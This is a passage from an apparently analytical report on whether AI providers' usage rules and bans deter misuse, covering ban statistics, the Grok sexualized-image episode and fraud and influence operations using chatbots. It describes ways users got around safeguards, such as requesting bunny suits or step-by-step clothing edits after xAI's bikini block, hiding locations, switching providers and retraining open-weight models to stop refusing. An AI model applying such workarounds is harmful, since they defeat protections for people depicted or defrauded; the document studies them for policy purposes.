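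Relaxing enforcement seems to have changed who took the course. It normally had about 30 students, but enrollment reached 86 after the professor announced the take-home exam. Some of the newcomers may have wanted an easy grade, and a few may have planned to cheat. A teacher who stops supervising exams may therefore see more cheating even if no individual student becomes less honest.

### Workplaces

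Kim and colleagues cited a survey of 48,340 people on employees' AI use, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covers 47 countries and includes more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Almost half of the employees who use AI admitted to breaking rules, for example by uploading customer data or other sensitive company information to a public AI tool. Some employees may not have known the rules, as 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

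Such behavior was more common where employers had rules:

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Share of employees reporting such behavior |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee not sure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The researchers infer that bans may be ineffective and that employees need clear guidance and education. But employers with a guiding policy also did worse than those with none, so if the table showed cause and effect, guidance would be harmful too. Better explanations are that companies are more likely to write a rule if they have sensitive data to protect or have already had an incident, and that employees with a policy are more likely to realize they have broken one.

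A ban can also raise these percentages while reducing misuse, because they appear to cover only employees who use AI. Suppose 60 of the 100 people at a company without a policy use AI, and 20 of them upload confidential files, which is 33%. At a similar company with a ban, only 15 people use AI, and 10 of them upload confidential files, which is 67%. The ban has halved the number of people uploading files, but the rate among users has doubled because the remaining users are all willing to break rules.

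Giving employees an approved tool might prevent more misuse than either a ban or guidance, because they could get the same help without sending data to a public service. Many employees could probably switch, since 70% of those who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided. But people have to know the approved tool exists. At Middlebury, which gave students free access to Microsoft's Copilot, only 10% knew about it.

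The survey can't show whether approved tools reduce misuse, since employers that provide them probably differ in many other ways. A large company could find out by introducing a tool in randomly chosen departments first and counting every department's uploads to public chatbots from the company network. Pressure on employees may limit any benefit, since almost half worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and those under more strain were more likely to use it carelessly.

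### Intentions, admissions and behavior

Students at Middlebury said that a ban would lower their AI use by 39 points. Researchers have measured much smaller effects in unsupervised work. The direct request lowered LLM use among crowd workers by about six points, and the share of reviews that Pangram labeled human-written was 12.8 points higher under ICML's ban than under its limited-use rule. These figures come from different people and tasks, and the ICML figure compares a ban with a milder rule. Even so, a university that relied on students' stated intentions would probably overestimate the effect of a ban.

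Asking people afterward whether they used AI can be just as misleading. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers whether they had used ChatGPT for the summaries, 15.8% of those who had not been asked to avoid LLMs admitted it, compared with 3.0% of those who had been directly asked. The detector's estimates for the same two groups were 27.6% and 24.0%. The request therefore reduced LLM use by four-fifths according to the admissions, but by only about an eighth according to the detector. Most of the drop in admissions was probably due to workers being less willing to admit use. Even among 31 workers whose LLM use was evident, for instance because they had pasted in text from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted it.

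Sometimes more people say they might break a rule than admit to having broken it. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, 52% of respondents would not rule out using AI to write code in the future when it was forbidden, nearly twice the share who admitted having done so. Some who left the option open in the anonymous survey may never do it, because they may hesitate when an assignment is due.

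A weakly enforced rule seems to have the most effect on people who were already hesitant to use AI. In Norway, the men used AI more than the women did, and 64% of the men rejected the idea that using it for course assignments was cheating, compared with 50% of the women. The men therefore had a stronger habit and probably felt less guilt, and the ban changed their intentions less. Crowd workers who often used LLMs in daily life were also much more likely to use them for the summaries. A teacher who announces a ban without enforcing it may therefore mostly stop students who rarely used AI anyway.

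## What AI providers' enforcement records show

AI providers can enforce rules more easily than most teachers, editors and employers, because every request passes through their computers. Anthropic and OpenAI close accounts for violating their acceptable-use policies, and Anthropic publishes how many it closes. These counts mostly measure how hard a company is enforcing its rules rather than how many people follow them, so they are weak evidence about whether written rules prevent misuse.

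### From a request to a ban

If someone asks a chatbot to write threatening messages to a former partner, the model may refuse, and other software also checks the conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using versions of Claude as classifiers, each of which looks for one kind of violation during the conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI also compare hashes (digital fingerprints) of uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material.

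In 2024, an automated system at OpenAI tracked each account's violations and warned users that they could lose their accounts. OpenAI described the purpose as "notice and education," which assumes that at least some violators don't know the rules. Its description includes no figures on how often warned users broke the rules again.

If the violations continue, OpenAI may block the misused feature or close the whole account. It can close an account immediately for something as serious as uploading child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's staff usually reviewed violations that could cost someone an account. OpenAI also uses milder penalties, such as preventing a user from sharing a conversation. The system resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lasting communities, except that users don't help design it.

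Users banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can appeal. Anthropic has them log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and its safeguards team can then investigate. At OpenAI, a person reviews each appeal. When either company finds what looks like child sexual abuse material, it notifies an American clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's policies also allow it to report users to the police.

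### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, far more than in any earlier period it has reported (Anthropic, 2026). The other figures below come from the company's February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 updates. The last column is calculated from them.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
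| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded about three times as often in early 2026 as in 2025. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to admit them.

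There was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, so the success rate of appeals is not the share of bans that were wrong. Suppose Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, about 0.4% of the bans in early 2026 were mistakes. If those who didn't appeal had as good a case as those who did, the figure was about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true figure is probably nearer 0.4%, since a spammer with 100 accounts has little reason to appeal for any of them. But some people with a good case may have switched to another chatbot instead of appealing.

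Online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. Anthropic reverses a much smaller share of appealed decisions, either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it is less willing to reverse its decisions. The comparison is loose because the EU figure includes decisions about individual posts as well as accounts.

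### Why the counts can't show whether rules work

Anthropic's bans fell in early 2025, then rose almost eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026. The rise doesn't show that misuse increased, and neither change shows whether the company's rules work.

Many of these bans may have nothing to do with harmful requests. Anthropic also bans people for violating its terms of service or opening an account from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and it doesn't break down the total by reason. Its two 2025 updates list only usage policy violations, while those from 2026 add the terms of service and unsupported regions. The earlier counts may therefore have left out bans that the later ones include.

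Providers also change their rules. Kimmins (2026) reported in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on repeatedly abusing Claude. A user who insults the chatbot every day could now lose their account for behavior that no rule mentioned before.

Better detection also raises the counts. In August 2025, the only method Anthropic described for finding child sexual abuse images was matching them to known ones. A newer classifier that recognizes uncatalogued images, which matching would miss, produced 2,018 of the company's 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026.

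Also, not every banned account represents a different person. *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI labs of operating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. That total is only 0.2% of the number of accounts Anthropic banned in early 2026, but smaller operators may do the same thing.

A provider can ban more accounts even as the share of accounts breaking its rules falls. Suppose it has 100 million accounts, 1% of them break the rules, and it catches and bans a fifth of those, or 200,000. A year later it has 150 million accounts, a clearer policy has cut the share of violators to 0.8%, and new classifiers help it catch half of them. It now bans 600,000 accounts, three times as many.

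To work out the share of users who break the rules, researchers would need to know how many accounts were active and what fraction of violations the company detects. Anthropic has instead told investors what share of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules, an estimated 5 to 7% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This can't be converted into a share of users, because a few large customers may account for much of the money. The figure does show that enforcement can be expensive for a provider, and Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

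Even a perfectly accurate violation rate would not show what caused it. A provider's users are normally all under the same policy, so there is no comparison group to show what they would have done under a vaguer rule or no rule.

### What OpenAI and the EU reports add

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for child-safety reports and government data requests in the first half of 2026, but not for closed accounts or appeals. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in that period, about eight times as many as Anthropic. The gap may be mostly due to ChatGPT having more users.

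The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and other internet services, requires companies to break down their reported enforcement actions by type of violation, how they found it and the restriction they imposed. This breakdown would help readers separate spam from harassment, for example, which they can't do with Anthropic's single total.

But OpenAI records warnings under the heading for suspensions in its EU data, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. If OpenAI started warning people earlier and had to suspend fewer of them as a result, its reported suspensions could still rise. OpenAI also counts each action separately when it takes several over the same content, and it cautions against comparing services or years directly. Anthropic's EU report covers only some features of Claude.ai.

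Enforcement data may improve in 2027. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so it must meet the DSA's strictest requirements by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. OpenAI has had to count its European users for this purpose, and Search Engine Journal puts the number at about 159.1 million a month. That number could serve as a denominator for enforcement counts, though it covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function.

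### Do users know the rules and think them fair?

Most people probably don't read a provider's policy before using a chatbot. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join an invented social network. Its terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. About 98% missed clauses that included a promise to hand over their first-born child as payment.

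Users who don't read a provider's policy can still guess that it prohibits bomb-making. But if they first learn of a less obvious rule, such as a limit on the countries where they may open an account, from a warning after they have broken it, the policy had no chance to influence them. Even well-written provider policies are therefore a poor test of what clear rules can do.

A ban could teach people the rule if it came with a reason. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" notify users of the details and reasons. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer who lost an account in July 2026 reported getting an email that said OpenAI had detected activity its policies didn't permit. The customer appealed and lost, still without a clear explanation.

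Anthropic's users have similar complaints. In October 2026, during a wave of anger on Chinese social media, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) described the appeals process as practically useless because about nine in ten appeals fail. It argued that those who appeal are mostly developers and other heavy users who depend on Claude for work. That may be true of many, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so some of the angry users were probably violating its regional restrictions. People who complain publicly are also an unrepresentative group, and they rarely volunteer what they did to get banned.

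Still, these users want a proper hearing, like the drivers in Tyler's Chicago traffic court. The ban and appeal figures can't show whether not getting one makes people less willing to obey Anthropic's other rules, because Anthropic doesn't report what people do after they win an appeal or open a new account.

People who report a problem can also feel ignored. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's European form to report harmful answers from ChatGPT. They got a response to one report in 20.

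Providers have a reason to keep explanations short, because detailed ones would help determined violators avoid detection. But a provider could name the rule and quote the offending request without revealing how its software detected it.

The records provide even less evidence about rules that users help set, because users don't vote on acceptable-use policies, including Anthropic's rules against abusing Claude.

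### The Grok images

In the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced a huge number of sexualized images of real people. xAI's January 2025 usage policy (xAI, 2025) already prohibited much of this. It forbade sexualizing children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner," and users who broke these rules could lose their accounts. The policy did not mention undressing people or putting them in bikinis, so a user might have claimed to be confused about pictures of adults, but not about pictures of children. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on January 2 that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently in violation of the policy.

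Grok made the rule very easy to break. In December, xAI had given it the ability to edit images on X, its social network. Users could reply to a photo and ask Grok to change the person's clothes, and the result appeared publicly in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo of the victim, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. Grok combined them into one, so the effort c in the inequality b > c + m + p·s fell almost to zero.

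*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Musk's joke may also have lowered m by suggesting that the company found such images funny. Although anyone could see who had made each request, users had little reason to fear a penalty while the company's chatbot kept granting requests like theirs.

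Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images were sexualized pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about three million sexualized images, including 23,000 of children. The figure for children was extrapolated from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Some of the three million may not have broken xAI's policy. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the estimate includes people in swimwear and doesn't separate altered photos of real people from images Grok generated from scratch.

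xAI then changed the product. On January 8 it limited image generation on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. A subscription costs money and usually leaves a payment record, so this may have made misuse feel riskier as well as more expensive. But the separate Grok app still let people generate images for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On January 14 the company announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing "such as bikinis," even for subscribers (Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* describes the change).

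The block worked only where xAI applied it, and only partly. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. To test the private chatbot, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves and asked Grok to sexualize them, often adding that the person in the picture had not consented. dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had said that they would use the picture to humiliate the person. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which covers the same test, reports that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers.

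Fontana and colleagues later measured how much misuse remained on X. From February 19 to March 27, they collected a roughly random sample of Grok's public conversations and examined 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as suspicious, and a person reviewed them all. In 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,041 conversations, a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented.

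It would be easy to put this 3% next to the January figures and conclude that the limits eliminated more than nine-tenths of the misuse. But the three estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Early January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29–January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone, real or invented | About 65% of images |
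| Fontana and colleagues | February 19–March 27 | Requests to sexualize a real person that Grok granted | About 3% of conversations with an image |

Fontana and colleagues have no earlier figure of their own, so they can't say whether the rate rose or fell. But the total number of images clearly dropped in January. The paywall is the most likely reason for the sudden drop, though investigations in several countries, public outrage and fading novelty may have contributed.

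Their results do suggest how people got around the block. Only 5% of the cases in the sample involved a specific request to replace someone's clothes with swimwear, which xAI had mentioned. Changes into any sexualized outfit, including bikinis, bunny suits and maid costumes, made up 54%. Many users asked for a series of small changes, such as opening two buttons on a shirt. Clarke expected offenders to switch less often than critics feared, but switching from a bikini to a bunny suit takes little effort. A safeguard would have to assess the finished picture as well as check for forbidden garments.

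Enforcement against individual accounts also looks like a missed opportunity. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, most of whom appeared only once. But 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine of them for 20%. Those nine averaged more than 30 cases each, all public and within five weeks. Closing their accounts early would have prevented up to a fifth of the misuse in the sample, if they hadn't opened new ones. It would not have stopped the hundreds of users who asked once, perhaps because they had seen others do it.

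xAI does not seem to have assigned many people to the problem. Grok's safety team reportedly consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X's annual risk reports to the EU didn't assess Grok at all, and one of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. The European Commission opened an investigation in early 2026 that was still unresolved in December.

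The rule has since become clearer. The policy in force since August 14, 2026 explicitly forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" (SpaceXSI, 2026). But the new wording did not come with a complete technical block. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes explicit videos that WIRED found on the service. Meanwhile, the EU has banned AI nudification apps, targeting the companies that offer them. The ban took effect in December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

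The Grok case is strong evidence that a prohibition in a policy document can't restrain people when the product produces what the policy forbids. It is much weaker evidence against clear rules in general, because probably few users had read this one, and those who had could see that xAI wasn't enforcing it.

### An experiment a provider could run

A provider could learn far more by varying its warnings at random. After an account's first minor violation, the provider could assign the account to one of four groups. The model would refuse the request in every group. One group would get nothing else, and another would get a standard warning. The third would get a warning that names the rule and explains how the request broke it, without mentioning a penalty. The fourth would get the same explanation and a statement that another violation could lead to a ban. Serious violations, such as sexualizing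 children, would stay out of the experiment and lead to a ban as usual.

The main outcome would be the share of users who break a rule again within 90 days. If the explanation alone reduced this share, confusion was probably part of the problem. If only the mention of a ban reduced it, deterrence would be the more likely reason. A short survey on whether users in each group thought the company had treated them fairly could test whether legitimacy plays a part.

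The provider would need about 13,500 accounts in each group to detect a drop in repeat violations from 10% to 9%. A sample that size would be impractical for a university but easy for a company that bans 11.4 million accounts in six months.

Recorded violations could fall after a warning even if users behaved no better. Warned users might learn to phrase requests in ways that the classifiers miss, so reviewers who don't know which group an account is in should read a random sample of its conversations. Users might also leave for another chatbot or open a new account. If a warning drove away a third of the users who would have offended again, repeat violations would fall by a third. The company should therefore report how many users left and, where it can, link new accounts to old ones, for example through payment details.

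The same approach could test the policy itself. A provider that rewrites a rule could show a short summary to half of its users a month before the rest, much as Matias displayed a Reddit community's rules in randomly chosen discussions. It would then compare how often each half broke the rule in a random sample of conversations, rather than counting bans.

Outside researchers can't do this without a provider's help, and they may not get it. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues applied to X for data on Grok under the DSA's procedure for research on systemic risks. X declined, so they collected public conversations through ten accounts set up for the purpose. They began after xAI had introduced its limits, so nobody can use their data to measure the limits' effect.

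## Where the comparison with deliberate bad actors fails

Almost all the evidence that people follow rules without much enforcement comes from students, reviewers, employees and paid research participants, hardly any of whom set out to harm anyone. Applying these results to fraudsters or propagandists assumes that the same things restrain both groups, which is mostly untrue.

### What norms depend on

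Norms work among students and colleagues under ordinary conditions that are easy to overlook. Students want to stay at the university and graduate. Each has one name and one record, so a finding of misconduct follows them from course to course. They deal with the same teachers and classmates for months or years, and some classmates can see how they work. Most students also agree that an exam should measure what they know, even if they dislike a particular rule about chatbots.

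Deliberate bad actors lack most of these conditions in their dealings with an AI provider:

| Condition | Student or colleague | Fraud ring | State-run influence operation | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership they value | Wants the degree or the job | Belongs to the ring | Works for the state or its contractor | Often none |
| Stable identity | Real name and a record | Replaceable accounts, invented people | Replaceable accounts, invented people | Replaceable accounts |
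| Repeated dealings | Same teacher or employer for months | Can switch providers | Can switch providers | May need to succeed only once |
| Peers who can see them | Classmates, coauthors | Coworkers who expect fraud | Superiors who expect results | Usually none |
| Agreement with the rule's purpose | Usually, at least in part | No | No | No |

Fraud rings have norms, but these support the fraud. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes a romance scam against Indonesian men that very likely operated from Cambodia. It had a lead-generation department, a reception team and supervisors. Workers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. These workers are visible to their colleagues and answer to the same boss every day, and everyone there expects the fraud to continue.

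Some of the workers may even agree with the rule they are breaking. In 2026 OpenAI also banned a second Cambodian network, which ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network's users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI can't tell who was there by force. But a trafficking victim may feel terrible about defrauding people and still do it because the consequences of refusing would be worse, so appealing to their conscience would be useless.

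Most honest chatbot users don't meet all the conditions in the table either. They have never met the other users, and few think of a subscription as membership of a community. They never wanted to commit fraud, so their good behavior isn't evidence that the provider's ban on it works.

Some people don't fit the table's division between ordinary users and bad actors. A teenager who uses AI to make a humiliating picture of a classmate intends harm, but is also known by name at school and has friends whose opinion matters. The school's rules might restrain the teenager even if the AI provider's rules don't.

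### Why clearer rules and cheap bans don't deter

In the inequality b > c + m + p·s, a typical fraudster has a large b and an m near zero. Fraudsters also already know that fraud is illegal, so a better-written policy adds nothing to the right-hand side.

Bans can also fail when replacing an account costs far less than misuse earns. Suppose a ring gains 1,000 a week by using a chatbot, and replacing a banned account costs 50 in fees and lost time. If the provider goes from banning the ring in half of all weeks to banning it every week, the expected weekly penalty rises from 25 to 50, and the ring is still 950 ahead. Nagin found that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity, but he also found that the penalty has to be unpleasant, so making bans more certain doesn't help here.

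Fast bans can still help, because an account that lasts an hour brings the ring less than one that lasts a week. They work by interrupting the fraud, whatever the fraudster thinks about the risk.

Even a permanent ban costs the ring only the difference between what it earns with this model and what it would earn with the next best one. If it earns 1,000 a week now and would earn 900 with another company's model, it loses 100 a week. A strict provider therefore does little to deter a criminal who can move to a lenient one, although it does stop contributing to the crime.

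### What OpenAI's cases show

OpenAI's published accounts of the operations it bans give some idea of how such users behave. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) described people who had promoted a supposed expert institute whose "sovereignty index" favored Russia. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators hid their location. Because they were already evading the rule, explaining it to them more clearly would have been pointless.

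Other users made little effort to hide what they were doing. A few people in the romance scam told ChatGPT that they were scam workers and gave "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice. They must have known they were scamming people, and they don't seem to have feared the provider much.

Operators also return after being exposed. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called Stop News. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operation had returned and was producing material for the same fake news outlets in Africa and Britain. The operators used ChatGPT for scripts and other companies' tools for videos. They generated far fewer images than before, a change that VIGINUM, a French government agency, linked to reports on the operation that Meta and OpenAI had published. Exposure seems to have changed how the operators worked without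 stopping them.

Some operators use several models at once or switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that an operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. In the February 2026 report, a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and apparently made images with Google's Gemini.

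In the most telling case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterward. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The refusal may still have limited the damage, since a better plan might have done more. The campaign flopped. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. But other companies' enforcement may also explain the failure. According to the user's own report, platforms had closed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

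The operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 depended even less on the model. Its Russian operators ran a front think tank in Latin America, and they too had hidden their location, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, so losing their accounts would have slowed that reporting. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

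These cases can't show how many bad actors a rule or the threat of a ban deters, because OpenAI can only describe people who tried to misuse its models and got caught. A would-be fraudster who reads the policy and gives up won't appear in any report. The cases do show that some organized groups treat bans as a routine part of operating, so we can't rely on bans alone.

### When there is no account to close

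When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer can't see how it is used and has no account to close. The developer also can't recall the files, so criminals can keep the old version even if it releases a safer one. People with the right skills can also retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests.

The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described an effort that involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and ran partly on local copies of Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. No change to OpenAI's policy, however clear or fair, could affect what the staff did with those copies.

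The license of an open-weight model still forbids such uses, but to enforce it, a developer has to learn of the violation, identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over them. A police agency operating in its own country faces little risk of this. Developers have more influence before they release a model, when they can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Companies that rent out access to open-weight models can also ban customers, because the customers' requests pass through their computers.

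### Halving violations without reducing harm

A rule that works only on ordinary users can look much more successful than it is. Suppose a provider records 1,000 violations in a month. Of these, 980 are minor and cause 1 unit of harm each. The other 20 belong to serious criminals and cause 1,000 units each. The provider then rewrites its policy so clearly that it prevents 500 of the minor violations and none of the serious ones:

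| | Violations | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 20,980 |
| With the clearer policy | 500 | 20,480 |
| With a measure that stops 5 serious violations instead | 995 | 15,980 |

The clearer policy cuts violations by half and harm by about 2.4%. Stopping five serious cases hardly changes the number of violations but reduces harm by almost a quarter. A provider that judged its work by the number of violations would choose the clearer policy, even though it prevents much less harm.

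The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much the violations differ in harm. If the serious violations were only ten times as harmful as the minor ones, the clearer policy would reduce harm by 42%. In a university course, where one chatbot essay does about as much harm as another, halving the violations would roughly halve the harm.

Influence operations seem to vary widely in impact. OpenAI rates them from 1 to 6, and few get above 1 or 2, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). The Russian think tank got a 5. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group behind it spread a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

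The scale measures how widely material spreads, which is only roughly related to harm. Two operations in the February 2026 report received a low 4 because news sites had published their articles, although hardly anyone responded to their social media posts.

Two posts that look identical in a count of usage policy violations can reach very different numbers of people. In one Russian operation, a single prompt produced seven short posts, six of which OpenAI later found on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. OpenAI thinks the difference came mainly from how many followers each account had.

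### Offenders who do respond to warnings

Some people who break the law online react to messages, which complicates the claim that rules have no effect on bad actors. The most direct experiments used computers that researchers had set up for intruders to attack. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) programmed some of these computers to display a warning as soon as an intruder got in, while the others displayed nothing. The first experiment lasted 131 days and recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second lasted six months and recorded 3,768 on 502 (durations from Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*).

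Warned intruders didn't leave immediately, and they came back as often as unwarned ones. But they stayed for less time, which could limit the damage they did. The warning shortened repeated intrusions less on computers with fast connections. Such computers are probably worth more to an attacker, so this fits the model, in which the same warning achieves less as b rises.

These banners did more than state the rule. An example on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programs, prohibits unauthorized use, threatens criminal penalties and says that the system records users' activity. If such a message shortens an intrusion, the reason is more likely to be fear of getting caught than respect for the owner's wishes.

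*Illegal roaming and file manipulation on target computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) reports a later randomized experiment on what intruders did once inside. A banner reduced harmful commands among intruders with limited privileges but had no such effect on those with administrator privileges, who control the whole system. The experiment measured intruders' level of access rather than their skill, and a beginner who guesses the right password can become an administrator. The banner had no significant effect across all intruders, which makes the result for the limited-privilege group less convincing.

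CrimeSolutions reviewed several of these experiments and rated warning banners "Ineffective." The rating seems right for an owner who wants to keep intruders out, though a little harsh given the shorter intrusions.

Warnings seem to work better on people who haven't yet committed to the behavior. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues (2022) studied warnings meant to deter people from seeking illegal sexual material. They couldn't ethically use such material, so they advertised a fake site for "barely legal" pornography, a legal genre. They randomly assigned 419 men who tried to visit it either to go straight to the entry page or to see one of four warnings first. Some warnings described harm and others mentioned the law or the police. Men who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter the site. But the researchers couldn't tell whether those who turned back went to another site, and men who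 click on an advertisement may be very different from people who have collected illegal images for years.

The British police tried something similar against attack-for-hire services, which charge a small fee to knock a website or a rival gamer offline. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young people in Britain who looked for these services that such attacks are illegal. Ben Collier and colleagues (2019) found in *Booting the Booters* that recorded attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising.

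Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, so something else in Britain could explain the difference. It is still plausible that the advertisements caused it, because many customers of these services are teenagers who may not think of what they are doing as a crime, and the advertisements reached them before they had paid. In the same study, well-publicized court cases had no consistent effect. A coordinated American operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the closure of many services, reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

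Timing may therefore explain part of the difference between these results and the banner experiments. An intruder who sees a banner has already broken in and has little left to decide, while a teenager who sees an advertisement can still close the page. This is only a guess, because no experiment has shown the same warning to both kinds of people. If it is right, a provider's warnings might do some good with people who ask a chatbot for their first hacking tool, since they may be as undecided as that teenager. Warnings would be less likely to sway a criminal ring with a payroll, which has already decided to break the rules.

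### What rules still do

A written rule can be useful against people who will never obey it, for example by giving them legal notice. An intruder who has seen a banner prohibiting unauthorized access can't easily claim they thought they had permission. A provider that has published its prohibitions can show that a ban wasn't arbitrary, and can sue for breach of contract if it can identify the user.

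Rules also let a provider act when no crime has taken place. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that seemed linked to Chinese government bodies. Some of the accounts had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media conversations. That work may have been legal where the users lived, but OpenAI banned the accounts for violating its policy on national security uses.

A rule can also help investigators decide where to look. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to criminals. All 100 criminals hide their location, and so do 9,900 other people. Then one in 100 accounts with a hidden location belongs to a criminal, compared with one in 10,000 accounts overall. That difference is a good reason to look more closely at the accounts with hidden locations, but it doesn't justify banning all 10,000, since 99% of them belong to people who aren't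 criminals.

Finally, rules can guide the honest people whom bad actors rely on. The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. If an outlet requires editors to verify the identity of new contributors, an honest editor has a routine reason to ask awkward questions. The Latin American staff of the Russian think tank apparently didn't know who they were working for, and some of them might have spoken up if they had known. Editors and researchers do meet the conditions for norms to work, because they have careers, colleagues and real names. But people will keep reporting what they notice only if someone acts on their reports.

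### What does most of the work

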